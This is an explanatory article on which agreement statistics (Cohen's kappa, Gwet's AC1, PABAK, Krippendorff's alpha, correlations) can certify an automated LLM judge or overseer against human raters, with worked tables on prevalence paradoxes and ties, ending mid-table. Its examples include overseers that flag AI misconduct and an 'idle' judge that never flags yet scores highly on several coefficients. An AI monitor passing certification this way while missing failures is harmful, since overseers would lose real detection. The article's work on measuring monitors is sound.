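# Which agreement statistics can validly certify an automated evaluator against humans

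## What does it mean to certify an automated evaluator against humans?

An automated evaluator is a system that scores, labels or compares pieces of work in place of a human rater. Most are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and researchers usually call them judges. A judge might mark a chatbot's answers to medical questions or pick the better of two summaries. A judge that watches another AI system at work and flags misconduct is an overseer. People can do all of this too, but they are slow and expensive, which limits how much anyone can test. The use of judges has grown fast. In healthcare alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 7 studies with such judges from 2024 and 81 from 2025.

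Before relying on a judge, researchers usually compare it with a human panel, meaning the particular people whose ratings serve as the comparison. The panel and the judge label the same sample of items, and a statistic summarizes their agreement in one number. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for scientific discovery, is typical. Its judges scored submissions on three qualities, and five experts scored a sample of the same material. On one quality, memorization, an agreement statistic called Cohen's kappa was 0.77 between the judge and the experts' combined labels, and ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 between pairs of experts. Results for the other two qualities were similar, and the paper concludes that the judges can score the benchmark at scale. Certification here means approving a judge for a use on the basis of such a number.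 Whether the approval is justified depends on what the number measures and on what the judge is approved to do.

### Kinds of judgment

The choice of statistic depends first on the form of the judge's output. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes four output scales, along with a variant in which the judge may decline to answer.

| Kind of judgment | Example |
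|---|---|
| Binary verdict | Does the answer mention the drug's main side effect? Met or unmet |
| Pairwise preference | Which of two summaries is better? A, B or a tie |
| Ordinal score | How clear is the explanation, from 1 to 5? |
| Continuous score | How good is the translation, from 0 to 100, with decimals? |

Unlike a binary verdict, an ordinal score can be close to a person's without matching it, and only some agreement statistics give credit for near misses. In the scientific-laws benchmark, the judge exactly matched the experts' five-level score for structure on 66.7% of items, but the weighted kappa, which penalises a miss by one level much less than a miss by four, was 0.84.

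### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person and a judge each decide whether 100 answers meet a criterion.

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: met | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Person: unmet | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two give the same label: (40 + 40) / 100 = 0.80. Some of that would occur even if neither had read the answers. Two raters who each say "met" half the time, at random, both say "met" on a quarter of the items and both say "unmet" on another quarter, so they agree on half. Chance-corrected agreement removes this share and rescales what is left:

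chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the table, the coefficient is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find such coefficients easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. Here the two raters disagree on 20 items, and chance would produce 50 disagreements. The ratio is 20 / 50 = 0.40, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

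The formula doesn't define expected agreement, and statisticians have defined it differently. Vanbelle and her co-authors work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. One calls 6 abnormal, the other 9, and they agree on 17, so raw agreement is 0.85. If chance means that both raters choose either label with equal probability, expected agreement is 0.50 and the coefficient is 0.70. Cohen's kappa instead assumes that each rater chooses labels at random according to that rater's own label frequencies, 30% and 45% abnormal. Expected agreement is then 0.52 and kappa is 0.69. Scott's pi uses the average of the two raters' frequencies for both and comes to 0.68. The choice of definition makes little difference in this example, but it matters a great deal when one label dominates, and kappa can then be low even though the raters almost always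 agree.

Krippendorff's alpha also calculates chance agreement by assuming that all raters share one label distribution, with a small correction for sample size. On the table of 100 answers it is 0.602, practically the same as kappa. Researchers choose it because it handles any number of raters, several kinds of scale, and items that some raters skipped.

Correlation, unlike agreement, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If people give four essays the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, but raw agreement is zero and Cohen's kappa is −0.23. The judge's scores can be used without adjustment to pick the best essay, but not to pass every essay scoring 4 or more, because the judge would pass two essays and people would pass only one. Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients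 are all equal on binary labels (0.60 for the table above), so reporting all three provides no more evidence than reporting one.

### What researchers report in practice

Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers that introduce or study automated evaluators to see how people validate judges. They classed 11 as mainly about graded scores, 7 as about pairwise preferences, 3 as about binary verdicts, 2 as about ensembles of judges and 1 as about several categories at once. Papers on graded scores mostly report correlations with human ratings, often two or three of them. Papers on pairwise preferences report accuracy, win rates or plain agreement. In the survey's table of practices, both Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha appear for only one work, JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of datasets with human annotations. Hardly any paper presents the way it handles ties, refusals or invalid outputs as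 a deliberate choice.

The most common evidence in this sample is that a judge ranks outputs roughly as people do, which leaves open whether its scores mean the same thing. The sample leans towards the field's early work, since 14 of the 24 papers date from 2023. The healthcare review by Li and colleagues covers work up to February 2026 and found a wider mix of measures. Among the studies whose figures they compared, 13 reported raw agreement with experts (median 0.83), 10 reported Cohen's kappa (median 0.78) and 13 reported a correlation (median 0.69). These medians aren't comparable, because they come from different studies and measure different things.

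### Why a cut-off is a convention

Readers usually judge whether a kappa value such as 0.60 is good by the scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, values below 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording for one worked example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and gave no derivation for them.

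Other authors divide the kappa scale differently. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a study of errors in machine-written references, reports a kappa of 0.67 between its judge and a human annotator. That is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but "moderate" on McHugh's stricter one, and *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* applies both scales. The BibTeX study uses a customary threshold of 0.70 and reports that its judge falls short. According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh proposed stricter bands because 61% agreement means an error rate of about 40%, which is too high for a clinical laboratory. The concern about consequences is fair, but the arithmetic confuses kappa with raw agreement. In a balanced table like the one above, a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to raw agreement of about 0.80.

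Deriving agreement bands would require knowing how much the judge's errors matter in the use at hand, and no general scale contains that information. In *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues (2023) reviewed 79 studies and found that the bands have "no connection to clinical importance". Among studies that reached a favourable conclusion, kappa ranged from −0.05 to 1.00.

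Some schemes tie the threshold to human performance instead. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus. It then counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa lies within one standard deviation of the human average, 0.801. This threshold has a firmer basis than a verbal band, though one standard deviation is still a choice. The accepted range also widens as the human raters' kappas differ more, which is an awkward side effect.

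### Agreement, reliability, accuracy and validity

Writers on automated judges often use "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably. Agreement is how close two sets of ratings are. Reliability, as *When to use agreement versus reliability measures* (2006) defines it, is whether ratings can tell items apart despite measurement error. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* explains the difference with body weight. A scale that errs by up to a kilogram separates heavy adults from light ones very well but is nearly useless for ranking newborns, although its error is the same for both. Reliability therefore depends on how varied the items are. Kappa does too, so a judge may have a higher kappa on a sample of very good and very bad answers than on the middling ones it will rate in use. In work on language models, "reliability" often means, more loosely, whether a judge gives the same answer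 twice or whether several judges concur.

Accuracy is the share of items on which a rater is right, and measuring it requires a truth established independently of the raters. Agreement with a person establishes accuracy only if the person is never wrong. Suppose the person in the table of 100 answers is right about 80 of them, and the judge disagrees with the person on 20. If those 20 are exactly the person's mistakes, the judge is right about all 100. If the person's mistakes are instead all among the 80 answers on which the two agree, the judge repeats those 20 mistakes, adds 20 of its own, and is right about only 60. In both cases, raw agreement is 0.80 and kappa is 0.60.

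Ratings are valid if they measure the quality they are supposed to measure, and raters can agree closely without doing so. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that both people and automated judges shift their preferences towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. Sharing such a bias raises their agreement. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note that correlation with human ratings supports only what measurement theorists call convergent validity, which means that a new measure correlates with one already known to be sound. They argue that for much of the text that automated judges grade, nobody has shown that the human ratings are sound, since instructions are often vague and studies define the same criterion in different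 ways.

Consistency among automated judges is even weaker evidence. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which tested models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, found that three automated judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did. But the judges' scores followed a different pattern from the humans' average scores.

### Four meanings of "as good as humans"

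The phrase can stand for at least four claims, and a judge may satisfy one while failing another.

| Claim | What it promises | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The judge gives the labels this panel would give | Agreement with that panel on new items |
| Replacement | The judge can take one panel member's place without loss | The judge and the member, each compared with the rest of the panel |
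| Accuracy | The judge is right as often as people are | An independent truth, applied to the judge and to people |
| Same conclusions | The judge leads to the same findings about the systems under test | Scores or rankings of those systems under both sets of labels |

The claim that a judge reproduces human ratings is the closest to what agreement statistics compute. But Narayanan (2026) argues in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that an agreement figure means little until researchers name the human panel. They must also say how they combined the panel's ratings into the single reference label used to score the judge. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge's agreement was 0.83 when matching any one expert counted, and 0.51 when it had to match the majority of the same experts.

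Someone deciding whether to hire another annotator or use a judge needs the replacement claim. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) object that the usual coefficients describe agreement within a group, whereas this decision requires comparing the judge with the group. They also object that no coefficient comes with a rule for answering yes or no. The judge and the human experts must also be compared against the same kind of label. In the scientific-laws benchmark, the judges were compared with the combined label of five experts, while the experts were compared with one another in pairs. A combined label usually carries less individual error than one expert's label, so the judges had the easier target.

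An accuracy claim compares the evaluator with people by scoring both against the same known answers, such as whether a program runs or crashes, or which records contain misconduct that the researchers planted. This claim matters most for an overseer, because its users care more about whether it catches real failures than whether it shares a reviewer's opinions.

For a benchmark, it may be enough that the judge leads to the same conclusions as human annotators. In the BibTeX study, the judge and the human annotator agreed on 419 of 521 fields, and kappa fell below the study's own threshold. Yet replacing the judge's labels with the human ones on that sample changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Averaging scores can also help. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations between judges and people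 as low as 0.14 on single samples of behaviour, but substantially better agreement after averaging the scores for each model.

A judge can also agree closely with people on individual answers and still rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose systems A and B each produce 100 answers, and people pass 80 of A's and 76 of B's. A judge that matches every human label, except that it passes 8 of the answers from B that people failed, agrees with people on 192 of the 200 answers. Its kappa is 0.88, "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, but it ranks B above A because it passes 84 of B's answers and 80 of A's.

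## Why can kappa be low when two raters almost always agree?

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, which depends on how often each rater uses each label. Two pairs of raters can therefore agree on the same share of items and have very different kappas. In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two results of this that they called paradoxes. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when a single label dominates, and it can be higher when the raters use a label at different rates than when they use it at similar rates. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) collects tables that show both. The tables below use its numbers, with a person and a judge as the two raters.

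### When one label dominates

Suppose the person and the judge decide whether answers meet a criterion, on two samples of 100 answers each.

| | Balanced sample | Skewed sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 40 | 80 |
| Only the person says "met" | 9 | 10 |
| Only the judge says "met" | 6 | 5 |
| Both say "unmet" | 45 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

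In the skewed sample, the person labels 90% of answers "met" and the judge labels 85% "met". If both assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on "met" for 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of answers and on "unmet" for 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, for a total of 78%. Their observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. Each sample has 15 disagreements, but random labeling would produce 50 in the balanced sample and only 22 in the skewed one.

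The difference comes from the rarer label, "unmet". In the balanced sample, at least one rater says "unmet" on 60 answers, and both do on 45 of those. In the skewed sample, at least one rater says "unmet" on 20 answers, and both do on only 5. Shankar and Bangdiwala also include a table with cells 90, 5, 5 and 0. Raw agreement there is 0.90 and kappa is −0.05, because each rater says "unmet" five times but the two never say it about the same item.

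Skewed samples are common in work on AI. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several judges to decide whether a chatbot's response broke the rules, points out that attacking a weak chatbot produces an extremely skewed sample. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scoring AI models built for geographic data agreed on one attribute for 13 of 14 models, yet kappa was 0.00. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one rater gives every item the same label and the other doesn't, because the observed agreement then equals the expected agreement.

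### When the raters use a label at different rates

In each of the next two samples, the person passes 60 of 100 answers. One judge is slightly more lenient than the person, and the other is much stricter.

| | Slightly lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 45 | 25 |
| Only the person says "met" | 15 | 35 |
| Only the judge says "met" | 25 | 5 |
| Both say "unmet" | 15 | 35 |
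| Judge's rate of "met" | 70% | 30% |
| Raw agreement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected agreement | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The strict judge has twice the kappa, although its pass rate is much further from the person's, because its verdicts are more strongly associated with the person's. The lenient judge passes 75% of the answers that the person passes and 62.5% of those that the person fails, so its verdict is a poor guide to the person's. For the strict judge, these figures are 42% and 12.5%. It fails many answers that the person passes, but when it passes one, the person usually does too.

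The strict judge passes 30 answers and the person passes 60, so they must disagree on at least 30, and raw agreement could not have been high. Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, recall Cohen's largely forgotten suggestion to divide kappa by the highest value that the two label rates allow. This gives 0.17 for the lenient judge and 0.58 for the strict one. But the division entirely removes the penalty for a difference in strictness. A judge that passed only half as many answers as people do would get a perfect 1 if people had also passed all of those answers.

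One formula explains both paradoxes. Let P be the difference between the two agreement cells, as a share of all items, and B the difference between the two disagreement cells. Statisticians call these the prevalence index and the bias index. Some algebra gives

expected agreement = (1 + P² − B²) / 2

A dominant label makes P large, which raises expected agreement and lowers kappa, while a difference between the raters' label rates makes B large, which lowers expected agreement and raises kappa. Expected agreement is 0.78 in the skewed sample, where P is 0.75 and B is 0.05, and 0.46 in the strict judge's table, where P is −0.10 and B is 0.30.

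### The same judge on different samples

Kappa depends on label frequencies, so it can change even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge flags 90% of true failures and leaves 90% of the other answers unflagged, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. If the reference labels are always right, raw agreement is 0.90 whatever the prevalence (the share of answers that are failures).

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives the value of kappa for two raters who make independent errors. If p is the prevalence, the raters are right with probabilities q₁ and q₂ on items of either kind, and A is their raw agreement, then

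kappa = c × p(1 − p) / [c × p(1 − p) + (1 − A) / 2], where c = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

If the reference is infallible, the judge above has c = 0.8 and (1 − A) / 2 = 0.05. Kappa is then 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 at 50% prevalence, but only 0.0079 / 0.0579 = 0.14 at 1% prevalence.

| Prevalence of failures | Share of flags that are right | Kappa, infallible reference | Kappa, person who is right 90% of the time |
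|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The last column uses a simpler version of the formula from *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, for two equally accurate observers. Here the human reference labels are sometimes wrong too, so kappa falls further even though the judge is the same.

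Whether a judge meets a kappa threshold therefore depends partly on how common failures are in the test set. If the reference labels were infallible, this judge would meet a threshold of 0.70 when a fifth of the answers were failures, but not when a tenth were. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, conclude that researchers can compare kappa values between studies only in broad terms. The calculation for this judge assumes that its accuracy stays fixed as prevalence changes, which may not hold in practice. For instance, failures in a test set with many planted ones may be more obvious than those in ordinary use.

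Pooling criteria can instead raise kappa. Suppose a rubric has one criterion that answers usually meet and one that they rarely meet. The judge ignores the answers and says "met" at random, 90% of the time on the first criterion and 10% on the second. The person says "met" at the same rates.

| | Easy criterion | Hard criterion | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Only the person says "met" | 9 | 9 | 18 |
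| Only the judge says "met" | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Both say "unmet" | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

The judge can't distinguish good answers from bad ones on either criterion, yet the pooled kappa is 0.64, "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, because the judge's ratings reflect only which criterion is harder. Rao and Callison-Burch advise researchers to state whether they pooled the criteria or averaged separate results, and to report both when a rubric has more than a few criteria.

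### PABAK and AC1

Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that stay high in skewed samples. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. It fixes expected agreement at one half, so that

PABAK = (raw agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × raw agreement − 1

PABAK is the kappa calculated after replacing the two agreement cells with their average and the two disagreement cells with theirs. In the skewed sample, the cells 80, 10, 5 and 5 become 42.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 42.5, and the coefficient is 0.70. For binary labels, PABAK adds no information to raw agreement because each can be calculated from the other.

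Gwet's AC1 has a more elaborate rationale. Gwet assumes that a rater labels some items with certainty and others by tossing a coin. Agreement counts as chance agreement only if at least one of the two raters tossed a coin, and in that case they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from the labels. If π is the average of the two raters' rates of "met", the estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the labels are evenly split and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Half of that is the chance agreement:

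AC1 = (raw agreement − 2π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

In the skewed sample, π is 0.875, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.22 and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.81. Here are the coefficients for all the tables from Shankar and Bangdiwala.

| Table | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample (40, 9, 6, 45) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Skewed sample (80, 10, 5, 5) | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
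| No shared "unmet" (90, 5, 5, 0) | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Slightly lenient judge (45, 15, 25, 15) | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Strict judge (25, 35, 5, 35) | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

AC1 reverses the effect of prevalence rather than removing it. In terms of the prevalence index P and the bias index B, chance agreement is (1 − P²) / 2 for AC1 and (1 + P² − B²) / 2 for kappa. For the same raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one label becomes more dominant. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports kappa, PABAK and AC1 together. It describes AC1's chance term as independent of the raters' label rates, but the formula shows that the term depends on them.

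Researchers who validate language models now often replace kappa in this way. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to measure agreement between models that select papers for literature reviews, because most candidate papers belong to one category. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa. Its test sets were designed so that one answer would be right for most items, and on one set the annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50. This agreement is good evidence that the items are what the designers intended, but weak evidence that the annotators could recognise an exception, because the set contained hardly any.

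### A judge that never flags anything

We can test whether these coefficients are suitable for certifying a judge by applying them to one that does nothing. Suppose three judges grade the same 1,000 answers, of which 10 are true failures. The first, from the prevalence table, catches 9 failures and raises 99 false alarms. The cautious judge catches 5 failures and raises no false alarms. The idle judge never flags anything.

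| | Judge with sensitivity and specificity 0.9 | Cautious judge | Idle judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False alarms | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 0.900 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Kappa | 0.137 | 0.664 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.800 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| AC1 | 0.888 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

The idle judge scores higher on raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 than a judge that catches nine failures out of ten. AC1 goes wrong because Gwet's model assumes that raters were certain when their labels are lopsided. The idle judge gives every item the same label, so under this model hardly any of its agreement with the reference is due to luck. The idle judge also scores 0.99 on the B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend over kappa. The B-statistic divides the sum of the squared agreement cells by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals, and one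 very large agreement cell dominates both sums.

Kappa correctly gives the idle judge zero, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between the other two. The cautious judge misses half the failures, yet its kappa is much higher than that of the judge that catches nine. If missed failures are serious and people can review 108 flagged answers, the judge that catches nine may be the better choice, despite its kappa of 0.14.

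The same difficulty affects human reference labels. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks harms from AI through social media comments, two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline. Kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one annotator chose the dominant label every time. The paper attributes this to the prevalence paradox and takes high AC1 values as evidence of strong reliability. The annotator may well have been right every time, but someone who approved everything without reading it would have produced the same labels. Neither AC1 nor kappa can distinguish these two cases. Doing so requires items that deserve the other label.

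### Is kappa's model of chance wrong?

The dispute over these coefficients is partly about what chance agreement means. Kappa's expected agreement is what the raters would reach if both labeled every item at random. Gwet considers this unrealistic because raters guess only on items they find difficult, and most of their agreement comes from items they know. Gwet also shows that if raters are equally accurate on positive and negative items, prevalence doesn't affect raw agreement. Any fall in kappa as prevalence changes then comes entirely from the correction for chance. On this view, a measure of agreement shouldn't fall when the raters' accuracy hasn't changed.

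In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They both say "present" for 118 and disagree about the other 7. Raw agreement is 0.94, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet expects such raters to be highly reliable and treats the negative coefficient as a defect. A critic can reply that one rater found two people without the trait and the other found five, with no overlap. If the purpose of the classification is to find people without the trait, these raters have shown no evidence that they can do it.

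Kraemer and colleagues sided with the critic in 2002. According to Moons and Vandervieren's *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025), they replied that it is hard for any measure to be reliable "in a very homogeneous population". Kappa is like a reliability ratio in this respect, which also falls when the items differ little. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* notes that random errors in classifying people make the measured link between a disease and its cause look weaker than it is, and that under certain conditions kappa indicates the size of that distortion. A low kappa in a skewed sample can therefore be a reason to doubt conclusions drawn from the labels.

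Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that AC1 measures something different from kappa. They point out that 2π(1 − π), which Gwet calls chance agreement, is the probability that two independent raters with the same label rate would *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. In their worst-case example, two raters each say "positive" for 90% of items and disagree on 20%, the most those rates allow. Kappa is then −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76, which many readers would take as a success.

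Gwet proved that AC1 is less biased than kappa. But Vach and Gerke observe that Gwet measures bias as the distance from a "true" reliability defined within the coin-tossing model. The proof would therefore persuade only someone who already accepted that model.

Kappa can be low when raters agree on most cases but disagree about which ones belong to a rare category. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators recorded whether 57 clinical trials had randomized individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement was 0.84, kappa 0.04 and AC1 0.88, and the paper recommends that researchers always use AC1. The raw figure corresponds to the 48 trials on which all three agreed (averaged over pairs of evaluators, agreement was 0.89). One evaluator labeled four trials "community", another six and the last none. Only nine trials received that label from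 anyone, so the two evaluators who used it can have agreed on just one. Kappa reflects this lack of agreement about which trials randomized communities better than AC1 does, though its 95% confidence interval ran from −1 to 1.

That interval suggests a better argument against kappa, that it is unstable when one label is rare. If a person and a judge each flag one answer in 100, kappa is 1 when they flag the same answer and −0.01 when they flag different ones. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. But stability is useful only if the coefficient measures the right thing, and the idle judge's AC1 would be very stable. Collecting more examples of the rare label makes kappa more stable, and the number needed depends on how precisely one must know the judge's sensitivity.

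Silveira and Siqueira take the opposite view after computing ten coefficients on more than a million tables. They rank Holley and Guilford's G (another name for PABAK) first and AC1 a close second. They argue that skewed tables are normal in research, so a good coefficient should cope with them. Their comparison begins with 17 tables chosen to represent agreement, neutrality or disagreement, which readers can check against their own intuition. But intuitions differ about the very tables in dispute, such as one where 90% of the labels match but the raters never both chose "unmet" for the same item.

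For certifying a judge, the critics of AC1 have the stronger case. With binary labels, a kappa of zero means that one rater's label carries no information about the other's. This is a meaningful reference point even if real raters don't label at random. AC1 and PABAK lack such a reference point. Menzner and Leidner note that both can be positive when two annotators label at random with the same skewed frequencies. On the easy criterion in the pooling example, where the judge ignored the answers, PABAK is 0.64 and AC1 is 0.78. Someone who only wants to know how often the judge's label will match a person's can use raw agreement.

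### Several names for one number

Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations add only one number to kappa, since they coincide on binary labels. Rao and Callison-Burch identify that number as the phi coefficient, which is also the Matthews correlation coefficient popular in machine learning. If a and d are the two agreement cells and b and c the two disagreement cells,

phi = (ad − bc) / √(product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

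Pearson's correlation reduces to this formula when each label is 0 or 1. Spearman's is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, and ranking only renames the labels when there are two of them. Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of answers and corrects for ties. The two raters order a pair the same way when one answer is "both met" and the other is "both unmet", which happens for a × d pairs, and they order b × c pairs in opposite ways. The correction for ties gives the same denominator.

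Kappa has the same numerator as phi, apart from a factor of 2, but a different denominator. The two are equal when both raters use the labels at the same rates, and otherwise kappa is closer to zero. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore treat a gap between them as a sign that the judge's label rate differs from the person's. For the strict judge above, which passes 30% of answers while the person passes 60%, phi is 0.31 and kappa is 0.26. The label rates themselves are easier to interpret, because the gap can be small or zero even when the rates differ. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, the person passes 50% and the judge 60%, yet phi is 0.41 and kappa is 0.40. If the judge guesses, both statistics are zero however different the rates are.

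Krippendorff's alpha has the same prevalence problem. On the skewed sample it is 0.32, like Cohen's kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch prove that on complete binary data alpha is practically the same as Fleiss' kappa, a version of Scott's pi for several raters.

None of these coefficients shows the direction of the judge's errors. If the strict judge had wrongly passed 35 answers and wrongly failed 5, instead of the reverse, it would be far too lenient, but raw agreement, kappa, phi, PABAK and AC1 would all stay the same.

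### What to report

The full table of four counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate every coefficient in this section from it. Both label rates should appear beside it, since they immediately show whether one label dominates and whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than people. A rubric needs a separate table for each criterion.

One chance-corrected coefficient is then enough, and kappa is a reasonable default for two raters and binary labels. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the coefficient before they see the results, since choosing afterwards can turn a failure into a success. They also recommend reporting raw agreement, the rate of each label, and at least one alternative coefficient as a check. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly reports alpha as its main measure, alongside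 kappa and raw agreement, because safety labels are often very uneven. Researchers should not apply kappa's verbal bands to an alternative coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied Landis and Koch's scale to AC1, and many others have done the same, although AC1 is usually higher than kappa for the same data.

To address the paradoxes, Cicchetti and Feinstein reported agreement separately for each label. Agreement on "unmet" is twice the number of answers both raters label "unmet", divided by the total number of "unmet" labels from both raters. It is 90 / 105 = 0.86 in the balanced sample and 10 / 25 = 0.40 in the skewed sample. Agreement on "met" is 0.84 in the balanced sample and 0.91 in the skewed one. The separate figures show that the raters in the skewed sample agree poorly only on "unmet", which can't be seen from the single kappa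 of 0.32.

Kappa is undefined when both raters give every item the same label, because expected agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend printing the counts in such cases and marking the coefficient as not available. The study of geospatial models again gives kappa as 0.00 for another attribute, on which the raters agreed about all 14 models, but perfect agreement can't produce a kappa of zero.

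## How do ties and abstentions change the result?

The tables so far gave each rater only two labels. A judge that compares two answers can usually call a tie as well, and some judges may decline to give a verdict. Researchers then have to decide which items to count, and this decision alone can change the agreement figure by more than 20 percentage points.

### One set of verdicts, several figures

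Suppose a person and an automated judge each compare answers from systems A and B to the same 100 questions. The person declares 30 ties and the judge declares none.

| | Judge: A better | Judge: B better | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: A better | 30 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| Person: B better | 5 | 30 | 0 | 35 |
| Person: tie | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

If the 30 human ties are dropped, the judge matches the person on 60 of the remaining 70 comparisons, so agreement is 60 / 70 = 0.86. If all 100 comparisons are kept, agreement falls to 0.60, because the judge never calls a tie and every human tie counts as a disagreement. A compromise is to give half credit when only one of the two raters calls a tie, so agreement is (60 + 15) / 100 = 0.75. For kappa on three labels, expected agreement is 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.35, so kappa is (0.60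 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.38. On the 70 comparisons without human ties, kappa is 0.71.

The right figure depends on how the judge will be used. If it only has to pick the better of two answers, its choice between equally good ones may not matter, and 0.86 describes its performance on the rest. That choice does matter when testing whether a new system is any better than an old one, because this judge names a winner in 30 comparisons where the person saw no difference.

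As with two labels, the figures don't show the direction of the judge's errors. If the judge had preferred A in all 30 of those comparisons, every number above would be the same, but it would count 65 wins for A and 35 for B, while the person counts 35 for each.

Unlike this decisive judge, a second judge sometimes calls ties. When the person names a winner, it names the same one 50 times, names the other one 4 times and calls a tie 16 times. It matches 20 of the 30 human ties and splits the other 10 evenly between A and B. A judge that calls every comparison a tie is a useful baseline.

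| | Decisive judge | Tie-calling judge | Judge that always ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop human ties | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Drop every comparison in which either rater ties | 0.86 | 0.93 | undefined |
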